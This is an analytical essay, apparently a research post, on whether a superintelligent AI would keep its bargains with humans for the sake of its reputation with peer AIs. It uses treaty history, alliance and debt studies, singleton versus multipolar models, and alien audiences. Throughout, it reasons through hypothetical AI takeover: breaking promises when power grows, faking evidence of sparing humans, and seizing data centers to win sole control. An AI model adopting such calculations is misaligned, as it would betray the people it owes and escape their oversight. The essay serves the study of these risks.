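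The evidence on compliance is less systematic but supports the same conclusion. According to Bunk's *Ely Parker's Ambivalent Legacy*, nearly all observers agree that the United States violated its treaties. Carlos and colleagues found that land in some present-day counties changed status as many as five times through treaties, laws or presidential orders. They cite historians who trace much of this renegotiation to broken promises, usually with the aim of shrinking a tribe's territory. The Great Sioux Reservation, for instance, shrank after the discovery of minerals there.

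In 1851, more than 100 Native nations in California signed 18 treaties with United States negotiators, agreeing to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and hid them, and the nations lost all the land without compensation. Senator Weller of California explained that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that the whole army could not have kept miners out once digging there became profitable.

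Tribes kept more of their land where settlers had less use for it. In Michigan, only 651 of roughly 8,000 Native people moved west under the government's removal policy. Carlos and colleagues think the others resisted more successfully than tribes in Georgia probably because demand for their land was lower. A bargain with an AI could likewise fail just because the AI had to give up more each year to keep it.

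### Whether removal was a mistake

The Indian Removal Act of 1830 allowed President Andrew Jackson to exchange land west of the Mississippi for tribal land in the existing states. In practice, his government forced tribes out. Assadi contrasts this with Jefferson's policy of persuading the tribes to adopt modern farming. He told Filan that tribes who did so would have needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could have taken the rest without harming them. He thinks Jackson abandoned a policy that was working, and that tribes further west reasonably decided to fight to the death rather than deal with a government they couldn't trust.

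The contrast between Jefferson and Jackson is too sharp, because Jackson's main change to removal policy was the use of force. Crepelle (2025) points out that Jefferson also proposed relocating tribes. The Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Indian Removal* describes a plan for voluntary removal that Secretary of War John C. Calhoun proposed in 1824 and President John Quincy Adams continued with little success.

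The Cherokees had done nearly everything Jefferson wanted. According to Crepelle, they had a European-style farm economy by the early 1800s and a literacy rate three times that of their white neighbors, and in 1827 they adopted a Western-style constitution. This infuriated Georgia, which extended its own laws over them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that those laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the ruling didn't prevent the Cherokees' removal. A small group signed a removal treaty in 1835 that the Cherokee Nation considered invalid, and the army later marched those who had stayed to what is now Oklahoma.

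This is a problem for Assadi, who expects AIs to spare humans if the two are well integrated. The Cherokees had joined the surrounding economy and used its courts. But they had remained a separate nation with its own legal system, which Hanson and Grace warn against. So the case is stronger evidence against relying on shared customs and trade than against relying on shared law.

If removal had made other tribes unwilling to deal with the United States, treaties should have become rarer, or the government should have had to offer better terms. Neither seems to have happened. Jackson's administration alone negotiated almost 70 removal treaties by 1837, the California nations signed theirs in 1851, and Spirling found that terms grew worse for the tribes over the century. Tribes that signed under duress may not have trusted the government at all, and their distrust could have led to fighting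 rather than to fewer treaties or better terms.

The United States and Native American tribes fought a great deal, including long wars on the Great Plains. Carlos and colleagues connect these wars to pressure on resources and to the standing army that the United States kept after the Civil War. Distrust may well have made the wars worse, but Assadi doesn't estimate by how much, and doing so would be difficult. Tribes that trusted the federal government completely would still have had reason to fight settlers who were taking their land.

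Removal opened about 25 million acres to settlers, worth about $31 million at the government's 1820 minimum price of $1.25 an acre. If Jefferson's plan would have delivered nine-tenths of that land anyway, then by this rough calculation breaking the treaties gained only the last tenth, worth about $3 million. The war with the Seminoles of Florida from 1835 to 1842 almost certainly cost more than that by itself.

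Removal could therefore easily have been a bad deal for the country as a whole, as Assadi says. But the Seminoles were resisting their own removal, not punishing the betrayal of someone else. Assadi's argument depends on onlookers having reacted to such betrayals, and the best evidence that they did comes from before 1815, when they were strong and had a British ally. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the period after 1815 better.

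### Britain as an audience

The tribes further west that saw the United States break its treaties were potential victims of the same treatment. In a world with several superintelligences, humans would rely on the AI's equals to penalize it for breaking a bargain, so a closer comparison is whether European powers penalized the United States for breaking those treaties.

Britain had an unusually strong reason to object to how the United States treated the tribes, because the United States had made a promise to Britain, a major power, about these weaker peoples. Article IX of the treaty that ended the War of 1812, printed in Infoplease's *Treaty of Ghent*, required the United States to restore to the tribes the possessions and rights they had held in 1811, provided they stopped fighting. Article IX should have nullified a treaty that Jackson had imposed on the Creeks in 1814 and returned the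 land they had ceded. The historian Robert Venables, quoted in Daily Kos' *Indians 101 American Indians in 1815* (2015), writes that the United States ignored the article.

Britain could see this happening and did not intervene. The National Park Service writes that the British nearly abandoned their Native allies after the war and stopped trying to prevent American encroachment. They also dropped a plan for an Indigenous buffer state, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. Their economic interests had been shifting from furs, which Native people supplied, to grain and raw materials. In the model's terms, visibility was high and the United States had made its promise directly to a peer, yet spillover seems to have been close to zero.

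Enforcing Article IX might have meant another war, which is a lot to expect of any outside government. Britain could have done something less drastic, such as demanding better guarantees in its next agreement with the Americans, but it may have learned too little from the breach to bother. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that colonial powers had no reputation for perfect trustworthiness to lose with other governments. Britain, France and Spain had also taken land from native peoples, so if they had objected on principle, they would have been open to the same complaint.

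European states sometimes objected to how another ruler treated a colonized people. Foreign pressure helped end King Leopold II's personal rule over the Congo in 1908, after reports of forced labor and mass killing. But Britain, the leading critic, also complained that Leopold was shutting out its traders, and the territory passed to the Belgian state rather than back to the Congolese.

American voters reacted to removal more clearly than any foreign government did. Opponents of the Act argued that it violated treaties and basic morality, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Jenkins and Gray (2023) found that House members from anti-Jackson districts who supported removal lost a significant share of their vote, and won less often than those who had voted against it. No other policy of that Congress mattered as much in the 1830 elections, but the electoral penalty didn't stop removal.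 White voters had little reason to fear being removed themselves, so moral concern is a more plausible motive for their reaction than fear of the precedent, although partisanship probably contributed.

### Princes who kept their lands

Conquerors have often left defeated rulers with much of their property. Assadi gives the example of Hyderabad, an Indian princely state whose royal family kept its lands throughout British rule and lost them in 1948, after the British had left. He also mentions the Aztec royal family, who became Spanish nobles. As he tells it, the Mongols planned to kill the population of northern China and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that taxing the people would be better.

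When Filan asked why the Spanish had ennobled the Aztec royals, Assadi said it made the territory easier to run, since people already agreed on who was king. The Mongols let farmers live because they wanted to tax them, so concern for reputation didn't drive that decision either.

The Indian case is less clear, because the British had made treaties with many princes, and each could see how the British treated the others. If the British had cared only about governing easily, they would have kept their promises only to the useful princes, whereas concern for their reputation would have led them to keep their promises to the rest as well.

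The East India Company's early conduct suggests little concern for reputation. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Mir Jafar, an army commander whom the company helped become ruler of Bengal in the eighteenth century. The company was soon effectively ruling Bengal itself. In the years before 1857 it annexed several more states, including Awadh. Those annexations helped provoke the rebellion of 1857, and in 1858 Queen Victoria publicly promised to uphold the treaties with the remaining princes.

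So reputation probably did matter after 1857, because the princes were useful. They helped the British govern a vast population, and they could join the next rebellion or refuse to support it. An AI that needed human leaders to keep human workers productive might treat those leaders the same way, but it would lose that reason once it no longer needed the workers.

The princes were also not fully independent, since Britain controlled their foreign relations. Humans might accept a similar arrangement if it were the best they could get. But Hyderabad's royal family lost its lands within about a year of Britain's departure, which shows how much such a promise depends on whoever made it.

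### What states lose when they cheat each other

Studies of alliances offer better data on reputation, although allies can usually do much more for themselves than the tribes or princes could. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) examined commitments made between 1816 and 1944 and found that states kept them about 75 percent of the time in war. A change in a state's power since signing strongly predicted that it would break its word. Major powers were also more likely to break theirs, and the article argues that this is because reneging harms them less. Both findings suggest that an AI would be more likely to break a bargain if it later became vastly more powerful.

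States do seem to suffer for breaking alliances. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, found that a record of honoring or violating alliances affects who forms new alliances and who gets into disputes. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* concludes that governments consider a potential ally's past behavior, and its model allows the effect of old violations to fade. According to *Previous commitments & future promises*, Gibler's analysis places the penalty on the leader who broke the agreement, so a state might escape much of it by changing leaders.

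Unreliable states still find allies. Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, show that other states spread the risk. They tend to put an unreliable ally into a large alliance, where its absence would matter less, or sign additional alliances in case it fails them. Narang and LeVeck also cite work by Michaela Mattes showing that partners write more precise agreements with states that have been unreliable before. Like deposits and advance payment, such precautions would let peers go on dealing with an AI that had betrayed humans, and the AI might lose far less than the 40 percent of dealings assumed in the base example.

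Peers might react more harshly if the breach looks threatening. Blandford argues that when states have violated security commitments, others have responded by forming alliances against them, building up weapons and refusing informal cooperation. Such a response would seriously harm even an AI that needed no trade. But the peers would respond this way only if they saw the betrayal of humans as a sign of danger to themselves, and Britain evidently saw no such sign in the treatment of the Creeks.

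Government debt provides the longest record. In *The Puzzle of Cooperation in International Debt*, Tomz (2007) studied three centuries of lending and found that lenders consistently relied on borrowers' reputations. He found surprisingly little evidence that creditors used military threats, trade sanctions or a joint refusal to lend to force governments to repay. Investors seem to have avoided bad borrowers just to protect their own money, which favors the learning theory of reputation over the punishment theory.

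The economist Mitchener gives punishment a larger role. "Supersanctions", under which some defaulting countries surrendered control of their finances to outsiders, were a common way to enforce debts from 1870 to 1913. After a country was sanctioned in this way, the interest premium it paid fell by about 8 percentage points on average. Humans could not impose anything like this on a superintelligence, though a coalition of its peers might.

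More recent work by Luis Catão and Rui Mano, reported by the IMF (2015), finds that governments that default pay larger interest premiums, and for longer, than earlier studies had indicated. Catão and Mano think these premiums are enough to explain why governments generally try to avoid default, even though other penalties seldom hurt much.

In nearly all these cases the victims had something to bargain with. A betrayed ally had an army, and an unpaid lender had money that the borrower might want again. Onlookers were usually in a similar position to the victim, so they could imagine being cheated themselves. None of these studies measured what a state lost by cheating people who had nothing left to offer, which is the case that matters for humans.

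### How far the comparison goes

Americans and Native people belonged to the same species, and some Americans sympathized with the tribes. Missionaries campaigned against removal, and voters punished some of its supporters. The tribes still lost most of their land. AIs might feel no sympathy for humans, in which case this history makes humans' prospects look better than they are.

The historical comparison could also be too pessimistic. Assadi blames the removal of Native Americans partly on Jackson's racism, and notes that people have often wanted land for their own group even when taking it left them worse off. An AI with no such feelings might keep promises that a hostile government would break, at least when it gave up little by keeping them. He concedes that an AI that saw humans as Jackson saw Native Americans would be dangerous even if humans had property rights.

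The United States also had mixed motives for keeping treaties. It might have been afraid of a war, short of money, worried about Britain or sincerely committed to its word. Several of these reasons weakened at about the same time after 1815, so the history can't show how well reputation would have worked alone.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the United States was not a single agent. In 1807 Congress authorized the army to remove squatters from tribal land, but the government rarely used that power, and the squatters gained political influence as their numbers grew. In 1841 Congress gave them a permanent right to buy public land they had occupied before it went to auction. Settlers and the state of Georgia got the land from broken treaties, while taxpayers across the country paid for the wars. So removing the tribes could be profitable for the people who pushed for it even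 if it was a mistake for the country. A superintelligence whose copies all served one goal would itself bear all its losses from a breach. It would be less likely to break a promise against its own interests, but it would also have no faction arguing that it should keep one.

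## One dominant AI compared with several lasting ones

How much a superintelligence would lose by breaking its bargain with humans depends on which other AIs exist. The superintelligence could be alone from the start, share power with other AIs until they merge, coexist with a few equals for a long time, or be one of many AIs of different strengths.

The table applies the yearly limit to these four worlds. An AI facing an end risk of h a year will give up at most δ(1 − h)vqS units a year to keep its bargain. In every row, the AI owes humans 1 unit a year and δ is 0.99. The other values are illustrative, and the two lasting worlds have the same end risk because nobody knows which would last longer.

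| World | S | v | q | h | Largest yearly cost the AI will bear | Average years of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI from the start | 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Several AIs that later merge | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2% | 1.94 | 50 |
| A few equals | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5% | 1.77 | 200 |
| Many AIs of graded strength | 10 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.5% | 1.58 | 200 |

The AI keeps its bargains with humans in all three worlds where it has peers, within similar limits. But each arrangement would break down for a different reason.

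A singleton, meaning a single dominant AI, would have no peers to gain from cooperating with, so it would give up nothing to keep its bargains with humans. Assadi told Filan that even if AIs had property rights, he would put the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at roughly 5 to 10 percent, largely because a singleton might emerge quickly.

A singleton might still spare people who were useful to it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the idea that a powerful agent takes someone's property if the property is worth more, after the cost of stealing it, than what the owner would produce with it. If people would produce more than the singleton could gain by stealing from them, it might prefer the small, repeated trades that Salib and Goldstein recommend. But it would have no reason to pay people who did no work.

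The example with AIs that later merge differs from the base example only in its end risk. Humans receive their share for 50 years on average. At the AI's discount factor, receiving the share for 50 years is worth about 40 percent as much as receiving it permanently.

Humans could do better if one of the merging AIs cared about them. Suppose the AIs combine their goals in proportion to their power, and an AI with a tenth of the power wants to give humans a tenth of its share. Humans would then get 1 percent of everything. Bostrom also describes a singleton that forms without a merger, when a self-enforcing moral code spreads to everyone because its followers favor each other. If the code covered promises to humans, the agents inside this singleton could keep penalizing anyone who broke one.

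A few equals could watch each other closely, so visibility is high. Spillover is lower, because equals have little reason to see humans' position as similar to their own and may be able to judge each other directly. Given the other values in the table, the AI keeps its bargain if a peer that learns of a breach withdraws more than about 11 percent of its dealings. The arrangement lasts as long as the balance of power does, unless enough of the AIs break their bargains together.

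*On owning galaxies* warns that an advanced AI could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign away all their property. The AI's peers might not hold this against it if they were confident that they would never fall for such a contract themselves.

Weaker AIs would have more reason to worry than equals, since a stronger AI might outwit them too. In the graded world, 6 of the 10 units of surplus come from weaker AIs that withdraw 40 percent of their dealings after a breach, and 4 come from equals that withdraw 20 percent, so the weighted average withdrawal is 32 percent. Visibility returns to 0.5 because there are more AIs to keep track of.

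This arrangement depends on the strong AIs continuing to need the weaker ones. If a strong AI could replace half of what the weaker AIs withdrew by running more copies of itself, its limit would fall to 0.985 units, slightly too low for it to keep the bargain. If the weaker AIs became useless to it, the limit would fall to 0.39 units.

### Who might still be watching a singleton

A singleton could be surrounded by agents that know exactly how it has treated humans. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity, if that helped it achieve its goals. These agents would matter as an audience only if they had goals of their own and could withhold something the singleton needed. Otherwise it could ignore their disapproval or redesign them.

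A successor that shares the singleton's goals has no more reason than a copy to punish the singleton for betraying humans. A successor with different goals might have more reason, but a singleton would try hard not to build one.

A singleton might create a peer by accident. Assadi told Filan that he expects the values of AIs to drift as some kinds are copied more than others, partly because neither brains nor neural networks store values separately from everything else. A singleton spread over many star systems would be especially prone to this drift, since its orders could take centuries to reach distant copies. Copies whose values diverged could become its peers.

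A singleton that foresaw such a split would have some reason to build a record of keeping its bargains. It would have a much stronger reason to prevent the split, and Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind-control technologies might make a singleton stable forever. If an AI honored its bargain with humans only because it might later lose control of its own copies, it could probably prevent that loss with less effort than keeping the bargain would take.

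### Aliens as a late audience

An AI with no rivals on Earth may still have peers that it hasn't met. This possibility underlies an argument that even an AI indifferent to humans would preserve the people who created it.

Suppose the AI one day meets aliens, or a superintelligence that aliens built. Neither side has a record of how the other behaves, and each may be afraid to let a stranger of unknown strength inspect its mind. How the AI treated its creators would be one of the few clues to its character. Living, prosperous humans would suggest that it can tolerate weaker agents and plan for the long term. An AI that had killed its creators might look too ruthless to deal with, and the aliens' AI might care about its own creators and punish others for killing theirs. So the AI might spare humans as insurance, even if it wasn't sure that aliens existed.

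The argument uses a model of "grabby" aliens to make such a meeting plausible. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) assume that some civilizations expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another civilization displaces them.

The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. If life has to pass through several very unlikely steps to reach our level, its chance of succeeding rises steeply with the time available. With six such steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Most advanced life should therefore appear in the distant future, on planets that stay habitable much longer than Earth. Expanding civilizations would prevent this by filling the universe before latecomers could appear, so anyone who sees an empty-looking sky, as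 we do, must have arrived early.

Hanson and colleagues argue that we don't see these civilizations because they expand so fast that they would arrive soon after their light did. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so it would be powerful enough to count as a peer.

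They could also be closer. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without producing signs visible from far away, so an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is there. It favors searching for alien artifacts and cites a proposal by Davies and Wagner to look for them in images of the Moon. A working probe in the solar system could already be recording how an AI treats humans.

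However, an audience that reacts only in the distant future would not influence most AIs, only those that hardly discount the future at all. At δ = 0.99 a year, a payoff 1,000 years away keeps about 0.004 percent of its value. For a payoff 200 million years away, the remaining fraction has more than 870,000 zeros after the decimal point. For a payoff that distant to keep even half its value, the AI would have to discount the future by no more than about 3.5 billionths a year.

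For an AI that patient, sparing humans might well be worthwhile, because doing so would take very few resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it will eventually reach. One commenter objected that a billionth could still be a galaxy, which an AI with only a slight preference for human survival would rather use for something else. That is a good objection to relying on an AI's mild kindness, but it matters less here, because the AI would be comparing the resources it uses to spare humans with the resources it expects to gain by sparing them.

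Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that aliens would treat the AI better for having spared humans, and that this better treatment would be worth 0.1 percent of its resources. The expected gain is a millionth of its resources, a thousand times what it would use to keep humans alive. But if it had promised humans a tenth of its resources, keeping that promise would take 100,000 times the expected gain. A very patient AI could therefore decide to let humans live because it might meet aliens, but it would not give humans a large share for that reason. The aliens would also probably not know what it had promised.

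Even the case for keeping humans alive faces several objections. The aliens might not care about humans, or might treat them as a minor issue. Australia has opposed Japanese whaling, for example, but the dispute has little influence on the two countries' relations. Sparing humans also takes so few resources that a ruthless AI would do it too, so the aliens would learn little from it. The AI could send a clearer signal by being much more generous, but that would take more resources.

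The AI would also have plenty of time to fake the evidence. It could kill everyone, keep records of human DNA, and grow new people shortly before the aliens arrived. If the aliens expected such tricks, the AI would have no reason to preserve anyone.

The AI might even decide that sparing humans was riskier, because they could build a rival superintelligence or side with the aliens. Even if it did preserve them, it might keep only a small population alive, in conditions nobody would choose.

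Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, adds other possible audiences, such as beings that run our world as a simulation and distant civilizations that base their choices on predictions of ours. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that this idea rests on poorly grounded assumptions about how aliens and superintelligences would think.

### Before an AI knows whether it will have rivals

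A superintelligence may have to decide whether to keep its bargain before it knows which of the four worlds it is in. Suppose it has peers now and gives humans 1 unit a year. Next year it will find out whether those peers will last forever or disappear.

If the AI breaks the bargain now, it saves this year's payment of 1 unit. But if its peers turn out to be permanent, then each year from next year on it will lose 2 units and save only 1. The present value of that net loss is 99 units. The AI therefore pays this year unless it thinks there is less than about a 1 percent chance that its peers will last. Even an AI that was 95 percent sure of being alone next year would pay now, though it would probably make no further payments.

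People who watch the AI keep its bargains while the outcome is uncertain would learn very little about what it will do later. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that it is honorable and would keep its bargains even if nobody were watching. If it is instead merely calculating, it has a 10 percent chance of slipping up during this period. A perfect record should then raise their confidence that it is honorable only to 11 percent.

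Many bargains would require nothing from the AI until it was clear whether its peers would survive. A promise to share distant galaxies, for example, requires little of the AI until it can reach them. If there is a 30 percent chance that peers will survive, and reputation is the AI's only reason to keep its promise, then humans who have already done their part have at best a 30 percent chance of receiving anything in return.

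Making bargains with several AIs wouldn't fix this. If five AIs each promised humans a share and one of them defeated the other four, the defeated AIs would no longer have the power to keep their promises, and the remaining AI would have no peers whose trust it could lose by breaking its own.

The AI most able to break its word is also the most likely to have no peers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the leading AI attacks its rival as soon as it can, and the rival survives only if it has already finished building a defense. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defense takes 10. A rival 15 days behind finishes its defense on day 25 and survives, but one 25 days behind wouldn't finish until day 35, five days after the attack. The model is too simple, since it assumes that the leader always attacks and that a finished defense always works. But a longer lead would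 still tend to make an AI stronger and leave it with fewer peers.

Similarly, Bostrom suggests that some of humanity's prudential reasons for following the norms of more advanced civilizations may depend on kinds of uncertainty that our better-informed descendants won't have. If the same is true of AIs, humans should try to collect as many benefits as they can while the outcome is still in doubt, preferring those that a later singleton can't take back. A cure that has already given people another twenty years of life was worth having, even if the AI later breaks all its other promises.

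But uncertainty will not restrain an AI if breaking the bargain could help it win. Assadi describes an AI that wants only to make paperclips and would compare how many it could expect from a violent revolution with how many it could buy by working and investing. He thinks such an AI would respect property if there were many AIs and it could not succeed alone.

A small chance of winning sole control of the world might be enough to make an AI break its bargain with humans. In the base example, an AI with permanent peers that pays humans 1 unit a year resists one-time gains of up to 98 units. Suppose that sole control would bring it another 100 units a year forever, worth 10,000 units today. If seizing the humans' resources raised its chance of winning control by 1 percentage point, the seizure would be worth 100 units, and the AI would break the bargain. So humans are especially at risk if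 they own something that could decide who wins control, such as data centers or chip factories.

### The dangers of several powerful AIs

Several lasting AIs have more reason than one dominant AI to keep their bargains with humans, but they are not necessarily safer overall, because they could harm humans without breaking any promise.

The most obvious danger is war between the AIs. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that AIs unable to make binding agreements would also keep spending resources on arms races and on monitoring each other, as countries do now. Better ways of making commitments could help them keep the peace, but would also make their threats more effective.

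Bostrom warns that independent powers might race to colonize space and use up resources that a single decision-maker could have conserved. Such a race would also make it harder for an AI to keep its bargain with humans. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives this as one reason AIs slightly motivated to keep humans alive might fail to do so. If protecting humans took a substantial share of any one AI's resources, and the AIs couldn't agree to slow down together, none of them could easily do it.

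A small handicap could become serious over time. If protecting humans made an AI grow 1 percentage point a year more slowly than rivals that started at the same size, after a century it would be about 37 percent as large as those rivals. Competition with peers can therefore make it harder for an AI to keep its bargains with humans, even though those peers also give it a reason to keep them.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also suggests that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from killing large numbers of people, for instance with a pandemic. Such an AI might be able to do enormous damage even if it were too weak to take over the world.

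A singleton has the opposite weakness, because nobody else can correct its mistakes. Bostrom compares it to putting all of one's eggs in one basket. In a world of separate states, other states can overtake or invade a state that has gone badly wrong, and some of its people can leave. None of this would work against a bad singleton.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that gambling once on one dominant AI could be safer than having several that would keep fighting. Suppose, pessimistically, that humans survive under one dominant AI only if it shares their values, and that there is a 10 percent chance that it does. If conflict among several AIs had a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, humanity's chance of surviving would fall below 10 percent after about 230 years, even if no AI ever broke a bargain. At 0.1 percent a year, that would take about 2,300 years.
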